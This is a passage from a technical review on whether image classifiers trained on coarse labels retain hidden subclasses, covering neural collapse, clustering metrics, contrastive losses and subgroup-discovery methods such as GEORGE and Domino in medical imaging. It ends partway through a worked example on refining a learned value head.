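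The contrast between natural and shuffled classes may also arise because shuffling makes the clustering easier, apart from its effect on training. Almost any set of image features, even from a network that never saw the shuffled labels, separates airplanes from dogs better than it separates two breeds of dog. A fair comparison would cluster a single trained network's features within both the natural and the shuffled groups. If the subclasses in the shuffled groups still separated far better, the training labels would not be the main reason for the contrast. Nguyen and Kornblith's layer-by-layer results suggest that both causes play a part. AMI rose even in layers far from the output, as one would expect if the test had simply become easier, but it rose most in the late layers, where the coarse labels presumably have the most influence.

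*How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (2026) examines a similar case, clustering images from classes the network never trained on. In 29 of 32 experiments with cars, birds, shop products and clothes, the new classes formed better clusters when the training classes were related to them. The paper's theory also requires that not too many new classes correspond to the same training class. Two dog breeds violate this condition in a network trained on "dog" and "cat", because both correspond to "dog".

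### Where probes and clusters disagree

Nguyen and Kornblith also fitted linear probes for the subclasses to each layer. Probe accuracy rose almost steadily with depth. AMI also rose overall but varied much more from layer to layer, even within the same block of a ResNet-50. The best layer for a probe is therefore not always the best for clustering.

Clustering and linear classifiers can also rank loss functions differently. Nguyen and Kornblith clustered images from other datasets using networks that Kornblith and other colleagues had trained for an earlier study. The networks were trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with nine losses and forms of regularisation. The earlier study had found that ordinary softmax training gave the best features for linear classifiers on new tasks. For clustering, several alternatives did better, including dropout, label smoothing and a sigmoid loss, and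 the difference was clearest on a set of dog and cat breeds. Squared error gave the worst clusters. When ResNet-50s were trained on coarse labels, squared error produced about the same AMI as log loss in most layers but a lower AMI in the last few.

Both disagreements have the same cause as the gap between nearest neighbours and linear probes in Xu and colleagues' results. If a loss or layer stretches the representation along a direction that doesn't separate the subclasses, a clustering method can miss them even though they are still represented.

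Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, had features that were harder to cluster than ResNet-50's. They also did worse than VGG-16 on the shuffled classes. But the transformer was a weaker classifier, with 81.3% coarse accuracy on entity-13 compared with 92.2% for the ResNet. Entity-13 has only about 68,000 training images, and transformers usually need more data than that. So the comparison doesn't establish that a well-trained transformer merges subclasses more than a ResNet does.

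For clustering images from outside the training set, coarse labels were often nearly as good as fine ones. Nguyen and Kornblith compared networks trained on superclasses and subclasses, using pictures of flowers, land seen from above, cars, and breeds of cats and dogs. Fine labels improved cluster purity considerably for the breeds, some of which were among the training subclasses, but only a little for the other three datasets. Fine labels therefore helped mainly when the new classes overlapped with the training subclasses, which is the case that matters for separating breeds such as poodles and beagles.

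### Clusters that change from run to run

To test whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images divide the dogs in the same way, Nguyen and Kornblith trained each network three times and compared the clusters with the adjusted Rand index. This score is based on how many pairs of images both runs put together or both kept apart. It is about 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones.

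The runs had very similar AMI in every layer, but their clusters were mostly very different. On the natural superclasses, two networks could match the true subclasses equally well while grouping the images differently. The exception was the late layers of networks trained on shuffled classes, where the clusters agreed across runs and matched the true subclasses well.

If two sets of clusters both match the true subclasses perfectly, they must match each other, so runs can differ greatly only when AMI is well below 1. But a low AMI doesn't imply such differences, since every run could have grouped the dogs by background. The runs differed, which suggests that no single grouping dominates the features of a natural class. Part of the instability may come from the clustering method, because a small change in the features can alter an early merge and everything that follows from it.

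Someone without fine labels could therefore train several networks and distrust any clusters that appear in only one. But clusters that appear in every run may still not match the subclasses. In VGG-16s trained on natural superclasses, the clusters agreed most between runs in the first layer, where AMI was low. That layer responds to simple properties such as edges and colours, which every run is likely to pick up and which have little to do with the subclasses.

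Another check that needs no fine labels is the silhouette score, which compares an image's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (2024) found that this score, computed after reducing the features to fewer dimensions, is highly correlated with how well clusters match the true classes. But the score measures only how distinct the clusters are. Dogs photographed on grass and dogs photographed on sofas could form two distinct clusters, each with as many poodles as beagles.

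## How training time, loss function and scale change what survives

A network that keeps training on coarse labels after it has learned them may lose subclasses that it could separate earlier. Xue and colleagues saw this when they trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, using the supervised contrastive loss for 1,000 passes through the data. They used linear probes to measure how well the features separated the 100 fine classes. Probe accuracy on test images rose for about 200 passes, with some fine classes reaching around 80%, and then fell. Accuracy on the 20 superclasses never fell, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the decline.

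For this setup, they report a subclass accuracy of 26.1%. The coarse-only limit is 20%, so even this network had not collapsed completely.

No one has proved why the subclasses fade, but a simulation with a linear network offers a clue. Apart from the learning rate, each training step changes the weights W by

4WM⁺ − 4WMWᵀWM

where M⁺ is the covariance of the class averages and M is the covariance of all training inputs. Early in training the first term dominates, which is how the network can learn the subclass. The second term contains W three times, so it grows faster as the weights grow. In the simulation, it caught up with the first term at almost exactly the point where the response to the subclass feature peaked. Xue and colleagues suggest that the second term then removes the subclass, but they did not check this in the ResNet.

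### Why another long run kept its subclasses

Yang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 for 1,000 passes, on merged CIFAR-10 classes, and airplanes and dogs still formed separate groups at the end. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Yang and colleagues | Xue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Log loss | Supervised contrastive |
| Coarse classes | Five arbitrary pairs | 20 natural groups of five |
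| Evidence after long training | A plot of one superclass | Linear probe on test images |

Differences in measurement alone could explain part of the disagreement. A plot with two distinct groups shows that the subclasses are still there, but not whether a probe would have done better 800 epochs earlier. Airplanes and dogs are also much easier to tell apart than, say, two kinds of tree.

Touvron and colleagues, however, got 71.8% with the same superclasses, so natural classes don't have to lead to an accuracy as low as 26%. The supervised contrastive loss doesn't have to either, since a linear probe reached 56.1% after Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) used a version of that loss on these superclasses in *Perfectly Balanced*. They also trained an ordinary classification head at the same time, with dropout and label smoothing, and any of these changes might have helped. Finding out which difference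 matters would require following probe accuracy through long runs that differ only in the loss or only in the classes.

The number of passes is also a poor guide to how far collapse has gone. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* proves, for certain networks trained with squared error and weight decay, that the following numbers of steps are enough, up to constant factors:

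- to fit the training data: (1/η) log(1/ε₁)
- to shrink the within-class variance: (1/(λη)) log(1/ε₂)

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and ε₁ and ε₂ set how small the loss and the variance must become. If the weight decay is ten times weaker, the second number is ten times larger, while the first stays the same. In experiments with a small network on MNIST, stronger weight decay also made the variance fall sooner. Two networks each trained for 1,000 passes may therefore be at very different stages of collapse.

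The paper does not measure subclasses, but it does limit how much the features can reveal about them:

I(Z; X | Y) ≤ V / (2σ²)

The left side is the information that the features Z hold about the input X beyond its label Y, including any information about the breed. V is the within-class variance after scaling the features so that the longest vector has length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each feature. In the earlier example of a nearly collapsed dog-and-cat network, V is about 0.0001. With noise of 0.01, the limit is about 0.54 nats, which is less than the 0.69 nats (one bit) needed to identify one of two equally common breeds without error. With noise of 0.001, the limit is 54 nats, so it no longer rules out identifying the breed. How much the variance must shrink before the breeds are lost therefore depends on how precisely one can read the features.

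### Broad distinctions come first

Networks generally learn broad distinctions before narrow ones. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) trained several kinds of network on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and counted an answer as correct if it fell in the right broad group, which was artifacts (522 classes), animals (398) or other (80). A ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy on these groups after six passes through the data, but needed 64 passes for three random groups of the same sizes. Choosing the right random group mostly requires recognising the exact class, so accuracy on random groups improves at about the same pace as accuracy on the fine labels.

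They suggest the cause is the effect in Hong and colleagues' theorem: networks learn common features faster than rare ones, and classes in the same broad group share many features.

Malashin and colleagues trained their networks on fine labels, so going on to learn the narrower distinctions reduced the loss further. With coarse labels, the loss may become small before many fine features have developed, which would fit the low species accuracy that Touvron and colleagues found after training on biological kingdoms. But Malashin and colleagues did not train on the broad groups alone, so their results don't show how many fine features a network would learn from coarse labels.

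They also compared the distances between classes in feature space with those in the WordNet hierarchy. The correlation rose quickly during the first five passes, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined. As the fine classes become more equally spaced, which is the second property of neural collapse, the features lose the information that two breeds of dog are more alike than a dog and a truck. Long training can weaken the similarities between related labelled classes as well as the distinctions between subclasses within them.

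### Losses that spread out a class

Some loss functions penalize a network for merging images of the same class. Unsupervised contrastive losses do this without using labels. They pull together altered versions of the same image, such as different crops, and push apart different images, even two photographs of beagles.

Xue and colleagues combined the two kinds of contrastive loss, with a weight of 0.8 on the supervised part and 0.2 on the unsupervised part. On CIFAR-100, this raised subclass accuracy from 26.1% to 41.4%. They also tried a harder version of the dataset, in which every image had an extra channel filled with a random value that could distract the network:

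| Loss | Subclass accuracy | Superclass accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 28.1% | 61.1% |
| Unsupervised | 34.1% | 52.3% |
| Both | 35.7% | 63.9% |

Here, training on coarse labels improved superclass accuracy but left the subclasses less readable than training without labels did. The combined loss did best on both.

But spreading out a class does not by itself separate its subclasses. Chen and colleagues add a term to the supervised contrastive loss that pushes apart different images within a class:

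−log [ exp(f(x) · f(a(x))/τ) / Σ exp(f(x) · f(x⁺)/τ) ]

where f(x) is the feature vector of an image x, a(x) is an altered version of x, and the sum runs over images x⁺ of the same class. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. Suppose a network spreads out the dogs, with poodles on one side and beagles on the other. If half the poodles now swap features with half the beagles, each taking its altered versions along, the loss stays the same, although the two groups are completely mixed. A sufficiently flexible network could produce either arrangement.

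Something else must therefore give similar dogs similar features. Data augmentation can help because the network has to give each image nearly the same features as its altered versions, and altered versions of two poodles may look more alike than the original photographs. When Chen and colleagues removed augmentation, subclass accuracy fell by 35.4 percentage points. Their other remedy is an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They append its features to the main network's before fitting the probe.

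These are some of their results for linear probes on the fine labels:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2 labels | CIFAR-100, 20 labels | MNIST, 2 labels | TinyImageNet, 67 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-only limit | 20% | 20% | 20% | 33.5% |
| Unsupervised contrastive | 77.6% | 60.5% | 98.4% | 44.9% |
| Supervised contrastive | 51.8% | 56.1% | 95.4% | 43.9% |
| With the spreading term | 77.1% | 58.7% | 98.5% | 45.8% |
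| With the autoencoder as well | 79.1% | 65.0% | 99.0% | 49.6% |

The spreading term helped most on CIFAR-10, where the two labels were "animal" and "vehicle". Chen and colleagues explain that a network collapses more easily when it has fewer coarse classes to separate. But the term mostly brought subclass accuracy back to about the level of training without labels, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy stayed slightly below that level. The autoencoder's features alone reached 62.9% on CIFAR-100, so much of the final 65.0% may come from the autoencoder rather than from subclasses that the first network preserved.

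Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, work out how much weight the unsupervised part needs. They give it a weight of α and the supervised part a weight of 1 − α. By collapse they mean that all training images of a class have identical features. With m classes and n images in each, the best solution avoids collapse exactly when

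α > (mn − 1 + E) / (mn − n + nE), where E = exp(m / ((m − 1)τ))

For ten classes with many images each, α must exceed 0.549 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.804 at a temperature of 0.9. At the common temperature of 0.1, with 200 images per class, the threshold is only about 0.005. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that the within-class variance closely followed the theory when n was taken as the number of images per class in each training batch.

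Avoiding collapse in this sense doesn't guarantee readable subclasses. Like the unconstrained features model, the theory leaves out the images. In its best solution, any two images of the same class are equally similar, so two poodles are no closer together than a poodle and a beagle. Whether breeds can be told apart in a real network depends on the architecture, the augmentation and the course of training, which the theory also leaves out.

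Lee and colleagues show that the spreading term used by Chen and colleagues can, on its own, favour solutions in which images of the same class are less similar than images of different classes. They also note that hardly anyone uses the simplified contrastive loss that Xue and colleagues analyse in their theorems. That objection doesn't apply to the CIFAR-100 experiment in which subclass accuracy rose and fell, because that experiment used the standard supervised contrastive loss.

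### Separated classes and transferable features

More spread is not always better. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with different values of α, and then fitted linear probes on 11 other datasets:

| Weight of the unsupervised part | Within-class variance | Average accuracy | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.1% | 62.8% |
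| 1 | 0.830 | 63.1% | 46.2% |

A moderate variance gave the best results, but the nearly collapsed network scored only about one point lower. One likely reason for the small gap is that the researchers measured variance and accuracy at different layers. Contrastive training usually adds a few layers, called a projector, between the main network (the encoder) and the loss. The table gives the variance of the projector's output, but the probes used the encoder, which may have collapsed much less.

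In 2021, Kornblith and colleagues found a related trade-off in networks that Nguyen and Kornblith later used for clustering. Several loss functions gave higher ImageNet accuracy than ordinary log loss and separated the 1,000 classes more clearly, but the networks trained with them transferred less well to other tasks. The choice of loss mainly affected the last few layers.

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, use this difference between layers on purpose. They want features that collapse, because tight classes make it easier to notice images that belong to none of them, and also features that transfer to new tasks. They therefore add two layers with fixed weights after the encoder, which encourage collapse there. In the encoder, an extra loss term pushes each image away from its nearest neighbour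 in the batch:

−(1/N) Σᵢ log (distance from image i to its nearest neighbour)

This term becomes very large if any two images in the batch get almost the same features. The researchers trained three kinds of network on 100 ImageNet classes and fitted probes for eight other datasets to each part. A higher NC1 means less collapse:

| Network | NC1, encoder | NC1, projector | Transfer error, encoder | Transfer error, projector |
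|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 2.18 | 0.39 | 41.9% | 66.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.76 | 0.34 | 47.7% | 63.1% |
| Small vision transformer | 5.77 | 2.75 | 52.6% | 63.5% |

In every case, the encoder transferred much better than the projector, which is only two layers later. This fits Hui and colleagues' finding that earlier layers collapse less.

It is less clear that the extra loss term caused the improvement. The full method lowered an ordinary VGG17's transfer error of 49.5% by almost eight points, but did not noticeably improve the transformer. The method also replaces batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics of the current batch, with a version that treats each image separately. When Harun and colleagues kept batch normalisation in the VGG17, the error rose to 52.0%, higher than without the method. Training with squared error gave a transfer error 17.7 points higher than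 training with log loss, which fits the poor clusters that Nguyen and Kornblith found with it.

These transfer experiments tested networks on datasets such as flowers, birds and aircraft, not on hidden subclasses of the training labels. A network could transfer well to flowers and still merge two breeds that were both labeled "dog" in training. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about subclasses, although a loss that reduces all variation within classes seems likely to harm both transfer and the representation of subclasses.

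Another approach trains the head itself to separate subclasses. In 2020, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton proposed subclass distillation, in which a network divides each class into several subclasses that it invents during training. The head has one output for each invented subclass, and the probability of "dog" is the sum of the probabilities of all the dog subclasses. An additional loss term encourages the network to use different subclasses for different images. A smaller network then learns to match the full set of probabilities, which contain more information than the labels "dog" and "cat". On datasets with known subclasses, the invented subclasses resembled the known ones. But researchers must choose how many subclasses to allow, and the network may divide dogs by background rather than by breed.

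### Larger networks and more data

Larger networks can keep more detail, although they also tend to do better at the coarse task. Xue and colleagues trained ResNet-18s of different widths without labels on CIFAR-100 with the distracting channel. Increasing the number of filters in the first block from 4 to 128 raised subclass accuracy from 11.7% to 38.5% and superclass accuracy from 23.5% to 57.4%. Both rose, so this doesn't show that width helps subclasses in particular. Sevetlidis's bottleneck experiments are more informative about that, because the narrow networks lost subclasses while still doing well on the coarse labels.

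Distinctions within classes became clearer with more data in the largest study, although more data might be expected to strengthen collapse. In *BIOCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 214 million images of living things by matching each image to a text giving its biological classification. These texts don't include the animal's sex or life stage, so the species is the coarse class, and males and females, or juveniles and adults, are its subclasses.

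The researchers trained versions on 1 million, 10 million, 50 million and 214 million images. With more data, the features became better for telling males from females and juveniles from adults. They also became better for recognising a species across life stages, for example when a classifier had seen only juveniles and had to identify adults. So the network learned what juveniles and adults of a species have in common while still representing how they differ.

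To see how both could improve, Gu and colleagues took the difference between the average features of two variants, such as the juveniles and adults of a species. They calculated what share of its squared length lay in the directions that separate species. This share fell as the training set grew, so the differences between variants became closer to perpendicular to the differences between species. The distance between variants also grew relative to the variation within each variant, which makes subclasses easier for a linear probe to tell apart.

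A theorem explains why the loss allows this. Suppose that μₛ is the feature vector of the text for species s, and that an image of this species has the features μₛ + δ, where δ is the variation due to sex, age and so on. The score for any species k is

(μₛ + δ) · μₖ / τ

If δ is at right angles to every μₖ, it changes none of the scores, so it can be large without affecting the loss. For a small δ in any other direction, the theorem approximates the effect on the loss as

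(1/(2τ²)) [ Σₖ wₖ (δ · μₖ)² − (δ · μₛ)² ]

where wₖ is the probability that the network gives to species k for an image with exactly the features μₛ. Species that the network would never confuse with s have almost no weight in the sum.

The same freedom lets a dog-and-cat network hold a breed feature that its head does not use. It explains why the variation can survive, but not why training would preserve it or make it clearer. The approximation also assumes that the network already gives the right species a probability close to one. In that case, the expression is close to zero in every direction, so the loss does little to move the variation to right angles. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved why the variants become easier to separate with more data.

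The theorem also can't apply to all species at once. The training data cover 952,257 taxa, while a network of this type usually outputs 768 features, so there is almost certainly no direction at right angles to every species vector. At best, variation within a species can be at right angles to the directions that separate it from the few others that look like it.

It is harder to say what the species labels taught the network because training began from a CLIP network already trained on about two billion captioned images, and such captions can contain words like "male" or "chick". The researchers also mixed 26 million of these captioned images into the new training. The shared starting weights can't by themselves explain why the versions trained on more biological images did better. But the version trained on the smallest dataset, a million images, did worse than the original CLIP network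 at predicting animals' attributes. That training seems to have removed some useful information, and only the larger datasets made up for it.

The text labels also differ from ordinary class labels because they include the genus, family and higher groups, so related species share much of their text. In a test on 10 million images, Gu and colleagues used only scientific names as labels. Predictions of where fish live got slightly worse, but the differences within species remained separate. Ordinary log loss with one output per taxon did worse on all their benchmarks, which they attribute partly to the difficulty of training so many outputs.

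The biggest obstacle to applying these results to a pet classifier is probably its small number of labels. To tell apart hundreds of thousands of species, a network must detect details of plumage, colour and body shape, many of which also differ between males and females or between young and old. If the same 214 million images were labelled only "animal" or "plant", learning such details would do far less to reduce the training loss. Gu and colleagues did not test labels that coarse.

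## Clustering for hidden subclasses in medical imaging and robustness work

In the experiments so far, the datasets nearly always listed the subclasses, but hospital data rarely do. A label like "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour, and a classifier can do well on the label as a whole while often missing one kind. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem hidden stratification and asks whether clustering a network's features can reveal the missed group.

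### Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

The main example is a DenseNet-121 that detects 14 conditions in chest X-rays, including pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had one. The training labels did not mention drains.

Before any clustering took place, a radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The researchers then labelled the test images for drains and computed the AUROC, which is the chance that the network scores a random image with the condition above a random image without it. It was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because a drain is the treatment, the network did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

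Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then checked whether clustering could have found the same group. They ran k-means on the last-layer features of the collapsed-lung images, with two to five clusters, and selected a pair of clusters with very different error rates. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% in the high-error cluster.

The features therefore separate some untreated cases from the treated ones, though perhaps not many. If the two clusters together contained all the collapsed lungs, the high-error cluster would contain only about 6% of them and about a quarter of the untreated ones. The other untreated cases would be grouped with the treated ones.

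The method failed on MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". The network detected metal implants much better than degenerative joint disease, with AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.76. Despite this difference, the clusters did not reveal either subclass. Implants made up 29% of one selected cluster and 26% of the other, and joint disease made up 12% and 8%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe their technique as a first attempt and leave open whether such clusters are useful in practice.

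### How GEORGE finds and protects subclasses

GEORGE, mentioned earlier for its account of why clusters form, turns this idea into a full training method. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, describe these steps:

1. Train a network on the coarse labels in the usual way.
2. Reduce its last-layer features to one or two dimensions. One option is UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE. The other is to keep only the "loss component", which measures how far an image lies on the right or wrong side of the decision boundary.
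3. Cluster the images within each coarse class, using a mixture of Gaussians. The silhouette score chooses the number of clusters, from two to ten. With UMAP features, GEORGE also splits each cluster into five and keeps any part that is distinct enough, because ordinary clustering often missed small groups.
4. Train a new network to minimise the average loss on whichever cluster has the highest one:

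max over clusters c of (1/n_c) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n_c is the number of images in cluster c, the sum runs over those images, and ℓ is the loss. A small cluster counts as much as a large one, so the new network can't do well on this objective if it does badly on a rare subclass that has its own cluster.

Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on four datasets with known subclasses. In Waterbirds, the labels are "land-bird" and "water-bird", and 95% of the birds appear on a background that matches their type. In a version of MNIST, the labels separate digits below five from the rest, and the researchers removed 95% of the eights. CelebA contains celebrity faces labelled "blond" or "not blond", and only 6% of the blond faces are male. ISIC contains skin lesions labelled "benign" or "malignant", and about half of the benign images show a brightly coloured patch.

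For each subclass on which the first network did badly, they looked for the best-matching cluster. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the subclass, and recall is the share of the subclass that falls in the cluster:

| Hidden subclass | Share of its coarse class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, eights | 1.2% | 54% | 74% |
| Waterbirds, water-birds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% |
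| Waterbirds, land-birds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% |
| CelebA, blond men | 6% | 14% | 88% |
| ISIC, benign without a patch | 48% | 99% | 59% |
| ISIC, benign with a biopsy | 23% | 77% | 92% |

All runs reached these levels, except on the eights, where 80% did, and the biopsies, where 70% did. Recall was low for lesions without a patch because GEORGE often split them into several clusters, which together contained over 97% of these lesions.

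Retraining had these effects on the worst subclass, measured by accuracy or, for ISIC, by AUROC:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | GEORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| MNIST | 93.9% | 95.7% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% |
| ISIC, without a patch | 0.922 | 0.912 |
| ISIC, with a biopsy | 0.875 | 0.876 |

The size of the improvement does not match how well GEORGE recovered the subclasses. ISIC had the best clusters and gained nothing, while CelebA had the least precise cluster and gained 13 points. Sohoni and colleagues suggest that the ISIC subclasses are harder to diagnose, since training with the true subclass labels did not help either. Better accuracy after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the original features separated the subclasses.

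For Waterbirds and CelebA, GEORGE clustered only the loss component. As Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge, this comes close to selecting the images the network misclassified. Blond men fell into one cluster because the network tended to misclassify them, but many blond women fell into the same cluster, which explains the precision of 14%. The results on these two datasets don't show that the features contained any information about sex or background beyond what was already in the output.

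The ISIC and MNIST results are better evidence because GEORGE clustered those features after reducing them with UMAP. It also found groups that Sohoni and colleagues were not looking for. In 70% of runs on ISIC, the benign lesions without a patch split further. At least 77% of the images in one of the resulting clusters came from lesions that had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. In 60% of runs on MNIST, the sevens split into two handwriting styles, one with a bar through the stem.

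The ISIC clusters may not come entirely from training on coarse labels, because that network started from weights trained on ImageNet, as did the networks for Waterbirds and CelebA. Only the MNIST network, a small convolutional network, started from scratch. Its features separated the digits clearly in a plot, though a fully connected network separated them much less.

### Why differences in accuracy make subclasses easier to find

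All of this work looks for subclasses on which a network does badly, and those are easier to find than others. If two subclasses of the same coarse class had identically distributed features, the head would produce the same distribution of outputs for both and be equally accurate on them, so a difference in accuracy means that their features differ.

Sohoni and colleagues give an example with two equally common subclasses. Suppose that a network classifies 90% of one and 60% of the other correctly. Of the images it gets right, 60% belong to the first subclass, and of those it gets wrong, 80% belong to the second. Someone who guesses "first" for every correct answer and "second" for every mistake identifies the subclass in 65% of cases. For accuracies x and y, the share is

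1/2 + (x − y)/2

With two coarse classes and a linear head, this guess uses only the network's linear decision boundary, so the best linear probe must do at least as well. But if the network is 99% accurate on both poodles and beagles, the formula gives 50%, which is no better than chance. The breeds might still be readable in that case, but this is not guaranteed.

Success at finding neglected subclasses therefore does not show that networks represent subclasses in general, because the subclasses in this sample were certain to be somewhat separated from the start. Chest drains and coloured patches are also more likely to be represented because they help predict the coarse label, and log loss rewards features that track differences in certainty. A distinction unrelated to the label has neither advantage, but the network can still represent it. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, merged CIFAR-10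 classes remained distinguishable even though the network was equally accurate on both members of a pair.

The guarantee also covers only whether someone with fine labels could tell the subclasses apart. Clustering can still miss them, as it did on MURA.

### Clustering with features from another network

Many recent methods cluster the features of a large pretrained network instead of those of the classifier under study. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, use networks such as CLIP. Their method, also called Domino, fits a mixture of groups by maximising

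Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

where j is a group, zᵢ is the outside feature vector of image i, yᵢ is its true coarse label and ŷᵢ is the classifier's prediction. A large γ favours groups in which the classifier makes the same kind of mistake, and a small γ favours groups of similar images.

The researchers built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. Each consisted of a dataset, a trained classifier and a known subgroup on which the classifier's accuracy was at least ten points lower, so the benchmark includes only subgroups with a large accuracy gap. Domino found the subgroup in 36% of cases, and earlier methods in at most 23%. Clustering therefore missed most of the subgroups, even though the classifiers performed differently on them.

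In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) apply a simplified version of Domino to medical images. They cluster CLIP features together with the classifier's predictions, but leave out the true labels so that the method also works on unlabelled images. To test the method, they added two artificial marks to chest X-rays and treated one, a hospital tag, as unknown. The clusters revealed the differences in accuracy that the tag caused.

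On real chest X-rays, the method consistently found groups with under 60% accuracy, while most groups had around 90%. Dividing the patients by recorded properties such as age and sex revealed no group with accuracy that low, and the clusters did not match age, sex or ethnicity. On a set of skin lesion images, the clusters matched visible properties such as colour and size, but not sex.

What these groups represent is hard to say without true subclasses to compare them against. Some may reflect the classifier's predictions more than the images, since Bissoto and colleagues set γ to 10 for the X-rays and 50 for the skin lesions. Their most striking group contains 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions. The classifier was right on only 5% of them, so it must have called at least 680 of the benign lesions malignant. A method that groups images partly by prediction would tend to put such false positives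 together even if the lesions had nothing else in common.

CAPRA (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Metadata*) avoids unexplained groups by starting from named properties, or axes, such as the patient's age group or the quality of the image. A separate model predicts each property from the image, and the predicted probabilities are calibrated on a small set of images with recorded properties. Doctors can then see whether a classifier fails on, say, older patients or blurred images.

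The researchers compared CAPRA's groups with groups based on the images alone and with ExMap, which clusters heatmaps of the image regions that influenced the classifier. These are the rates of agreement with the recorded property most closely tied to the classifier's failures:

| Grouping | Eye photographs | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images alone | 37.6% | 29.1% | 72.2% |
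| ExMap | 37.4% | 27.8% | 84.2% |
| CAPRA | 83.3% | 81.7% | 70.5% |

CAPRA had a large advantage on the first two datasets, but it was given examples of the properties that the test scored. On the chest X-rays, where the property was the direction of the X-ray beam, ExMap matched it more closely without any such examples. CAPRA's use of examples makes it closer to a linear probe than to clustering, and it can't discover a subclass that nobody has named. *Beyond Metadata* presents the axes as a tool for auditing, not as an exact recovery of the true groups.

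### Whether the classifier's own features are too weak

Outside features have practical advantages regardless of what a coarse-trained network retains. Domino needs only a classifier's predictions, so it works on commercial systems whose features are inaccessible. Because CLIP was trained on captions, Domino can also describe each group in words.

But Eyuboglu and colleagues also found that some features revealed subgroups better than others. Using the same clustering method throughout, they compared features from CLIP, a large image network called BiT, and the last layer of the classifier itself. They scored each by the share of the top ten images in a discovered group that belonged to the true subgroup. On photographs, CLIP and BiT both beat the classifier's features by nearly 15 percentage points.

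The gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on the hidden property to make its predictions, as with chest drains. In those cases, the classifier's features were competitive with the outside ones on medical images, but they did worst for subgroups that were merely rare or badly labelled. This is the expected result if coarse training makes a distinction prominent mainly when it helps with the coarse task.

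GEORGE's results are more mixed. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered BiT features on CelebA, precision for blond men rose from 14% to 93%, and accuracy on the worst subclass after retraining rose from 53.7% to 87.3%, compared with 89.3% using true subclass labels. On the other three datasets, BiT features did worse than the classifier's own, and the eights in MNIST never formed their own cluster. A general-purpose network can evidently miss distinctions that a network trained on the task has learned.

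Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue more strongly against clustering by the classifier's features. They argue that training teaches a network to ignore irrelevant variation, so its features may suppress the irregularities that cause its mistakes. They instead cluster X-rays by how much fine and coarse detail each contains. The classifier's AUROC varied more between these clusters than between random groups of the same sizes and label proportions, sometimes almost twice as much.

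That comparison shows that image detail is related to failure, but not that the network's features have lost that detail. Since the AUROC differs between the clusters, the features must keep some information about it, though perhaps too little for a clustering method to find.

The same caution applies to the CelebA result. GEORGE's original clusters there used one number per image, while BiT supplied 2,048, so the classifier's other features might have separated men from women well. A linear probe for sex on all the classifier's features would show whether they did. Comparing that result with the same probe on the ImageNet weights the classifier started from would show whether training on hair colour had made sex harder to decode.

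## Whether a value learned for a coarse concept can later be refined

A network can learn a value much as it learns a label. Suppose people train one to give high scores to things they want more of, and at first they want dogs of any breed. If the score is a weighted sum of the network's features, the value is just another head. It scores all dogs alike, which becomes a problem only if people later decide that poodles should keep the value and beagles should lose it.

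Changing the value with little extra training requires four things. The features must still separate the breeds, and a few labelled examples must be enough to find the difference. Someone must specify which breed keeps the value, and the new head must not change the scores of anything else, such as cats.

### Changing only the head

Take a nearly collapsed network like the one described earlier. Its dogs lie at (1, ±0.01) and its cats at (−1, ±0.01), with noise of standard deviation 0.002 on each axis. The poodles are the dogs at +0.01. The old head has the weights (1, 0), so it gives every dog a score of about 1. A new head with the weights (0.5, 50) separates the breeds:

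poodle: 0.5 × 1 + 50 × 0.01 = 1

beagle: 0.5 × 1 − 50 × 0.01 = 0

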